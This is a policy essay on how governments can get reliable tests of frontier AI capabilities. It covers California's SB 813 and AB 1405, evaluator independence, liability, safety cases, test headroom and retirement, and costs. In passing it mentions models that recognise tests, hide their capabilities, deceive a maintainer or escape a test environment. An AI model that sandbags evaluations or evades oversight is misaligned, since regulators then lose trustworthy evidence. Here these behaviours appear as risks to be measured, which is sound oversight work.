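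SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use, and California's Government Operations Agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives the deadline as May 2027, presumably because Newsom later ordered agencies to speed up. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

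The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. Supervising private auditors still costs public money. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a 2025 version of the registry, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual funding of CAISI, the federal testing centre.

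California may go further. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside AI companies and set standards for an adequate audit. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The federal government has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees the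 whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Companies still choose the tests of what a model can do, and the outside auditor assesses whether their controls work.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge

An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not get another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the registry law, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)). Without falsifying anything, such an evaluator could keep using an old biology test suite that the company likes and leave out the new one that might delay a release.

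Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI have a large part in designing the evaluations used to govern it, and that these evaluations also serve as marketing. AI companies and regulators also draw on the same small group of people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives developers' reports.

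California's rules deal with part of this problem. Under SB 813, a company may pay its evaluator at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. An evaluator may still hope that a favorable result will win it another contract. An earlier version of the registry law barred auditors from working for a company in the 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, and from auditing a company if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

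A stronger remedy would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. All developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign and rotate the evaluators, much as Euro NCAP limits how often one laboratory can test the same brand. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse for accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. The public body would not have to write the tests, but it would need enough expertise to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

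Evaluators also want better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work and would gain from a rule requiring it, but its point about timing is right.

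Leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that this is not enough. An evaluator with a staff login may run 500 questions that every recent model answers correctly and still know no more about the danger than an outsider would. Access becomes useful if the evaluator runs a test that the model could fail, says beforehand what a failure would mean, and can publish the result without the company's permission.

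### Liability and insurance

Liability lets people who are harmed sue the developer, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. Ordinary law may still allow such suits.

If the suit is for negligence, the tests matter again, because the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's network. The developer says it tested the model's hacking ability before release. The hospital's expert replies that every recent model scored above 95% on that test, so the developer could not have learned anything from the result. The court then has to decide, perhaps three years later, whether the test was already out of date when the model was released.

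If a victim sues a developer, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant under SB 813 but does not settle the case. An early draft of the bill went further, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a designated private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Even a certificate based on an outdated test would have made it harder for the victim to win.

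Strict liability avoids this argument, because the developer pays for the harm its model causes no matter how careful the developer was. The court needs only proof that the model caused the harm, not a test of the model. That proof may be difficult to get if the attacker also used a search engine and two other models.

Both kinds of lawsuit come after the harm, and damages cannot undo a death. The threat of a lawsuit can still make companies more careful in advance, and suits over small harms may expose careless testing before a large one occurs. This argument works well for common harms such as fraud but less well for a catastrophe, partly because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, so removing the fault is worth up to that amount to society. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying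 $1 billion, its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the fault.

Mandatory insurance would make more money available for claims and give the insurer a reason to look for faults. But the insurer has to estimate the risk. To break even on $1 billion of cover, it must charge $1 million a year if the yearly chance of a full claim is one in a thousand, and $20 million if the chance is one in fifty. Car insurers can estimate this chance from accident records, and American insurers also pay for crash tests. An insurer of frontier models would have few records of past losses, so it would depend on tests run by the developer or a hired evaluator. It might also exclude the worst losses from cover, or charge all developers the same premium, which would remove the reward for being careful.

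### A developer's argument for its own model

A regulator could instead require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The main claim might be that releasing the model will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer could support this by showing that the model is too weak to help an attacker, that its safeguards block dangerous requests, or that staff would notice misuse and stop it in time.

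This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A reviewer can spot a weak argument without having a test suite, for instance by asking what the previous model scored on the same test. The argument can also still hold when a test stops being useful. When Anthropic could no longer show that its models were too weak to help a novice, it could still point to its safeguards.

But an argument that relies on safeguards needs tests too, because somebody has to try to get past the safeguards, and the methods for doing so improve over time. A reviewer also sees mainly the dangers that the developer has thought of. If nobody at the company considered that an agent might deceive a software maintainer, the safety case won't mention it. A reviewer who has designed tests is more likely to notice the omission.

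### Size, security and accidents

Some duties depend on facts that anybody can establish without measuring what a model can do. A threshold based on computing power or revenue usually lets a developer tell before training starts whether the law will apply, but it is a crude guide to danger. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk.

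These thresholds also go out of date. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions, and it collected public comments on them until June 2026 (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The legislature would have to pass any change. Deciding whether a threshold still covers the right models would require evidence about what smaller models can do.

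Security rules also need no capability test if they apply equally to every large model. An inspector checks who can copy the weights and whether the company would notice a theft. But if the law demands stronger protection for more dangerous models, somebody has to measure how dangerous each model is. Incident rules are similar. No capability test is needed to see that a model has entered another company's database, but whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53 puts it, depends on what the model could have done next.

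### Audit standards and spot checks

All the rules that rely on private tests leave open the problem of telling whether those tests are current. An audit standard could solve some of it with little extra work by requiring a developer to publish, beside each score, its previous three models' scores on the same test. Anyone who saw 95%, 96% and 96% would know that the test could hardly register further improvement. The comparison would not reveal a danger that no question covers, or a model that had recognised the test.

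As customers, government agencies can also ask for newer evidence. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for continuing evaluation instead of one-off assessments, and find authority for it in existing American law on performance measurement and procurement. That would help with models that agencies buy, but a developer could still sell a model to everyone else.

Spot checks are better at catching dishonesty than at catching outdated tests. Suppose developers publish twelve model reports in a year and the regulator reruns the tests behind three of them, chosen at random. If four of the twelve contain false scores, the regulator has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of those four. But if a developer honestly reports the result of an outdated test, rerunning it produces the same uninformative score. To catch that, the regulator needs some newer tasks of its own, or an evaluator who has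 them. A small private set for each danger might be enough, since the regulator would use it to check the developer's conclusion, not to replace all of the developer's tests.

The table separates the rules that need no capability test from those that leave the test to somebody else.

| Rule | Who supplies the capability test |
|---|---|
| Registration by computing power or revenue | nobody |
| Equal security rules for all large models | nobody |
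| Reporting of accidents defined by what happened | nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | nobody |
| Strict liability | nobody |
| Published frameworks and model reports | the developer |
| The September 2026 accord | the developer, with an outside check on its controls |
| Independent verification | the private evaluator |
| Liability for negligence | the developer beforehand, both sides' experts afterwards |
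| Mandatory insurance | the developer, or an evaluator working for the insurer |
| Safety case | the developer, with a reviewer to judge it |

The first five rules would still work if every existing test suite became useless. A government can use them to learn who is building large models and what has already gone wrong, but not whether a model about to be released could help someone make a weapon.

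A government needs evidence about the model to stop such a release. A law might let it block a model only if it shows a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under such a law, officials would have to prove the danger before it caused harm. They could use the developer's own results, a whistleblower's documents or an outside evaluator's report. If these relied on an outdated test, or the developer had never looked for the danger, officials would quickly need a new test and somebody who could defend it in court.

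## What continuous test writing takes

A regulator can have a new test ready at short notice only if somebody is already working on one. Writing tests is a cycle that the regulator has to repeat for every danger it wants to measure.

| Step | People and resources | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new abilities | analysts who try out new models and read incident reports | an outsider or an accident reveals the ability first |
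| State the risk to measure | subject experts, and the officials who will use the result | nobody can name a decision that a score would change |
| Write the items | specialists who also know how models fail | the best model scores 80% on the first day |
| Get human baselines | qualified people who did not write the items | experts disagree about the right answers |
| Check the scoring | engineers who read through models' attempts | an agent that does nothing gets marks |
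| Secure the setting | security engineers and live monitoring | a model reaches a machine outside the test |
| Run the test | computing power, early access to the model, staff who can get the best out of it | the score jumps when somebody gives the model better tools |
| Interpret the result | statisticians and subject experts | officials issue the same warning about every model |
| Retire or replace the test | money set aside in advance, older models for comparison | models outgrow the test before its replacement is ready |

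### Items, baselines and scoring

Few people can write hard test items. Esposito and Zhang describe a hard item as one that takes years of professional experience to answer, that no rule or reference book settles, and that a model cannot get right by imitating understanding. Experts may have to argue over the correct answer. They think ten thousand ordinary annotators, who would mostly write easy and medium items, could not replace a hundred people who can write hard ones. In the pay records Esposito and Zhang studied, people with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more per hour than in their main jobs, while people doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra.

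Human baselines also take a lot of expert time. RE-Bench has only seven research-engineering problems, but its human baseline comes from 71 attempts by experts. Each attempt took up to eight hours, so the total could be as much as 568 hours.

The comparison between people and models depends on how much each may spend. METR (2026) points out that a tester has to convert people's time and a model's computing into a common unit, such as dollars. It also thinks that on most tasks today, the benefit of extra spending diminishes faster for models than for people. If so, a model could beat the experts when both have $100 to spend and lose to them when both have $10,000. A safety regulator should probably choose an amount that an attacker could afford.

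Faulty scoring can make results too high or too low. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer service. On two other benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a task whose instructions omit a file path that the scoring program requires, so a capable model fails unless it guesses the path. Faults that lower scores are worse in a rule-out test, because they make a dangerous model look weak. A tester can easily catch faults that raise scores by running an agent that does nothing, but usually has to read through failed attempts to find faults that lower them.

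### How far ahead to aim

A test that matches today's best model will be too easy by the time it is finished. Let *b* be the number of months it takes to build, *L* the number of months it must last, and *d* the number of months in which the length of task that models can do doubles. By the end of the test's life, models will be able to do tasks

2^((b + L) / d)

times as long as they can today, so the test has to reach at least that far.

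AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If a test takes that long to build and must last a year, *b* + *L* is 17 months. If *d* is eight months, AISI's earlier estimate, the test must reach about 4 times today's frontier. If *d* is 4.7 months, AISI's later estimate, the test must reach about 12 times the frontier, and if *d* is 3.6 months, as reported for METR's latest tasks, about 26 times.

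Suppose the best model can now do tasks that take a person a working week. At the 4.7-month pace, the longest tasks in the new test should take a person about twelve weeks. The test also needs tasks of one, two, four and eight weeks, or every model will score zero at first. Even twelve weeks may be too short, because a time-horizon estimate becomes unreliable before the horizon reaches the longest task. METR's suite had tasks of up to 30 hours, but METR stopped trusting its measurements above 16 hours, which suggests doubling the longest tasks to about 24 weeks.

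Human baselines then become a serious problem. Four people attempting one twelve-week task would work for nearly a year between them, which costs about $190,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Even if all four work at once, they add almost three months to the time it takes to build the test. The build then takes nearly eight months instead of five, so the longest tasks have to take nearly 19 weeks, and timing people on those takes longer still. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the required task length keeps growing without limit, so no test built this way could last a year. At a doubling time of eight months, it levels off at just under five weeks.

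Testers can avoid this by using experts' estimates of how long a task takes, as METR does for most of its longest tasks, though estimates are less accurate than timings. They can also divide a long attack into stages and time different people working on the stages in parallel, but only if a person can start a stage without having done the earlier ones.

The formula assumes steady progress, so a sudden jump can make a test go out of date sooner than planned. If one new model triples the length of task that models can do, it uses up more than seven months of the test's life at the 4.7-month pace. Underestimating the pace also shortens a test's life. A test designed in November 2025 to last a year, using AISI's eight-month estimate, would have lasted only about five months after completion if the true figure was 4.7 months.

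The starting point may also be wrong, because developers have unreleased models that can do more than the public ones. Length is only one source of difficulty. Zero Energy was harder than The Last Ones mainly because nobody had deliberately built a route through it. The formula also ignores leaked items, coverage gaps and test recognition, any of which can make a test useless even when it has plenty of headroom left.

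### A rule for retiring tests

A regulator that has spent a year on a test may be slow to admit that it no longer works. It can guard against this by fixing the conditions for retirement before the first model takes the test. For a rule-out test, the rule could be:

1. The regulator publishes the date on which it adopted the test and records the score below which it will clear a model.
2. It starts building a replacement when the best model's time horizon reaches half the length of the longest tasks.
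3. Once models from two developers have scored above the clearing score, it stops using the test to clear new frontier models. It can still use the test for weaker models.
4. It suspends the test if a random check finds that more than 5% of the items are faulty or have leaked.
5. The test expires after twelve months unless somebody outside the team that wrote it confirms that it still works.

The "half" in the second condition comes from the headroom formula. If a test takes five months to build and the doubling time is 4.7 months, the frontier horizon slightly more than doubles during the build. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, the regulator should start building when the horizon reaches about 40% of the longest task. A set of written questions has no scale of task length, so the regulator could instead project the recent rise in scores five months ahead.

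The other numbers are a matter of judgment. The third condition is reasonable, though it may seem wasteful because a frontier model could still score below the line. If other developers' best models all score above it, a low score from a new one is a reason to check whether the set-up is faulty or the model is hiding what it can do.

Replacing a test once scores approach the maximum, such as after three developers pass 90%, suits tests that rank models. For a rule-out test with a clearing score of 20%, that would be far too late.

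### Computing, staff and access

Computing costs vary widely between tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 attempts. Hugging Face estimates that running each model eight times on each benchmark, to measure its consistency, would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. A single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

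For written questions, testers can often cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions provide most of the information. For agents, the best method known cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These shortcuts are less useful to a safety regulator than to somebody choosing a product, because a regulator looking for something a model does once in a hundred runs needs hundreds of runs.

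Government testers' budgets differ just as widely. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people. AISI also gives grants and does research on making AI safer, so a body that only wrote and ran tests could manage with less.

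For a body like AISI, $36,000 per model is affordable. Time with the model can be harder to get. Some testers told Axios that they now have days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer caps how much they can use it. The nine-benchmark comparison took about 2,400 attempts per model. Running each attempt eight times in five days would mean completing about 160 an hour, day and night.

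A bigger budget does not help much if evaluators' access depends on the AI companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" and that this leads to short testing windows. The companies also hold most of the data and logs evaluators need, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. Taylor says the American team he helped set up in 2023 had neither the money nor the access to work inside the frontier laboratories. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would solve more of this problem than extra staff would.

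Some test items are expensive to obtain. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty items would cost $1 million to $2 million.

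A regulator that bought the flaws would also have to decide whether to tell the software's makers. Telling them would get the flaws fixed, but the test items would no longer be secret, while keeping quiet would leave the public exposed for the sake of a test. Testers can avoid both the price and this choice by writing new software with flaws built in, but that software may be less like what attackers face.

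### Letting AI write and check the items

AI can do part of this work. A model can sort test items by the risk they measure, as one did for Prandi and colleagues. It can also search for leaked copies of items, draft variants, and flag suspicious attempts for a person to read.

Letting AI write test questions is safest when a program can check the answers, because the program will catch a mistake in the answer no matter who wrote the question. Mathematics is well suited to this kind of checking. Taylor cites a public benchmark that the company Harmonic and the American Institute of Mathematics are developing, in which mathematicians design problems with formally verifiable answers. Answers in tests of most dangerous abilities can't be checked this way. For example, no program can confirm that a laboratory protocol would work.

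Designing a good test of a new ability is still beyond current models, judging by METR's November results.

Letting a model find the flaws used in a test can also leave the test with no headroom, because it will contain no flaws that the model can't find. When Canal raised the cost of unpublished flaws, one frontier developer replied that its model could find new ones on the open internet. A model searching real systems for flaws could also cause another incident like those of the summer.

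Tests of agents often use a language model to score the results, because people are too slow and expensive. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that such scores inherit the grading model's biases and failings. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks, and the grader also accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. The model then appears to solve 28%. A regulator that clears models scoring below 25% would wrongly refuse to clear this one. Having experts mark a random sample of the answers would reveal the error. They would have to repeat the check for each new model, because a grader may score one model's style higher than another's.

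Testers also give up some secrecy when they use a commercial model to draft test items, because its developer may be able to see the drafts and may later have a model of its own tested on them. A regulator can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but these models are usually less capable.

### Who should do the work

A body that covers only one danger may struggle to keep test writers busy. If a suite takes five months to build and lasts twelve, its specialists have five months of building work a year. A body that covers the four dangers in the European code of practice has an average of 1.7 suites under construction at any time, or 3.3 if each suite lasts only six months. That is enough work for a permanent team, but the four subjects need different specialists.

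*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to divide the work. A government institute that writes its own tests is independent of the companies, can protect secrets and can use classified information. But this is expensive and does little to encourage outside evaluators. Working jointly with contractors brings in rare skills and still lets the institute oversee the work, though coordination takes time. Grants let outsiders try unusual ideas, but with less control over quality. The developers have the expertise and could write the tests cheaply, but they have an interest in favourable results.

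Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the writers may need classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to develop trials of how much a model helps people who have only unclassified information. They assumed that such trials would be relatively cheap to develop, but the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so small grants are unlikely to pay for many of them.

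*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that public bodies may need to do more of the evaluation themselves if the risks stay high and uncertain and there are few developers and few new models, but that they need private help when there are many audits. At present the risks are uncertain and new models come out often, so this advice points to a mixture of public and private evaluation.

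Governments could also share the work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could write and run the most critical tests for other countries, since these institutes can get access to models most easily. This would save money and let small countries use tests they could not afford to build.

It would also make them dependent. When the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, a country relying on those reports would have had to wait. If the leading institute overlooked a danger, everyone else would miss it too. Sharing secret items also increases the risk of leaks. If each of ten institutes has a 3% chance of leaking a suite in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 26%. Institutes can reduce this risk by sharing methods, software and results while each keeps its own items. AISI already publishes Inspect,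 its software for running tests, and Hugging Face describes a common format for results that lets one group build on another's expensive runs. Full records of those runs may reveal the tasks, though, so they suit public tests better than secret ones.

Most regulators would probably do best with a small in-house team that commissions tests and checks them. The team would watch for new abilities, state the risk, interpret the results and decide when to retire a test. Contractors would write the items and collect the baselines, and the team would check a sample of their work. This costs much less than a full institute, and the regulator still decides which dangers to look for.

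A team that only reads other people's tests may lose the ability to judge them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that leaving a test to outsiders is safer when a public body could tell if the test did not work. The team can find a broken item by trying to solve it, but may not notice that a whole kind of attack is missing. It could keep its skills up by writing one small suite of its own each year, which would also give it private tasks for spot checks.

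### Public tests or protected items

People who agree that governments should pay for new tests still disagree about whether to publish them. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of standard tests alongside the government's classified ones, starting with defence against biological threats, child safety, and provenance (methods for showing where AI-generated material came from). The tests should show what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy AI systems without these test results. Taylor argues that published methods and repeatable measurements keep testing independent of the institutions that do it, because anyone can check the work.

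Esposito and Zhang would keep live test items secret and publish only the procedures. To be accountable, a testing body would disclose who governs it, how it chooses its item writers, how it looks for leaks and when it retires items. A company that cites a score as evidence of legal compliance would have to disclose when the test was last updated and how difficult its items are. Esposito and Zhang also warn against complete secrecy, because outsiders could not tell whether a developer had influenced the test. In their model, they assume without proof that publication makes a test wear out faster, but what happened to SWE-bench Verified supports that assumption.

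Both proposals call for published methods and testers who are independent of the developers. They disagree mainly over whether an outsider should be able to rerun a test that is still in use. Secrecy makes faults harder to find. If the items in a suite are as faulty as those in SWE-bench Pro, and only the body that wrote them can read them, the faults may last as long as the suite does. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting a few outside experts read live items in confidence, and by publishing every retired item with the answers that models gave.

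Publishing test items does little harm when training for the test produces the result the regulator wants. A developer that trains its model to pass a public provenance test may produce a model that labels its images properly. Biological threats are the least suitable of Taylor's three starting points. A developer could raise or lower its model's score on public questions without changing how much the model would help an attacker, and the most realistic questions might themselves help attackers.
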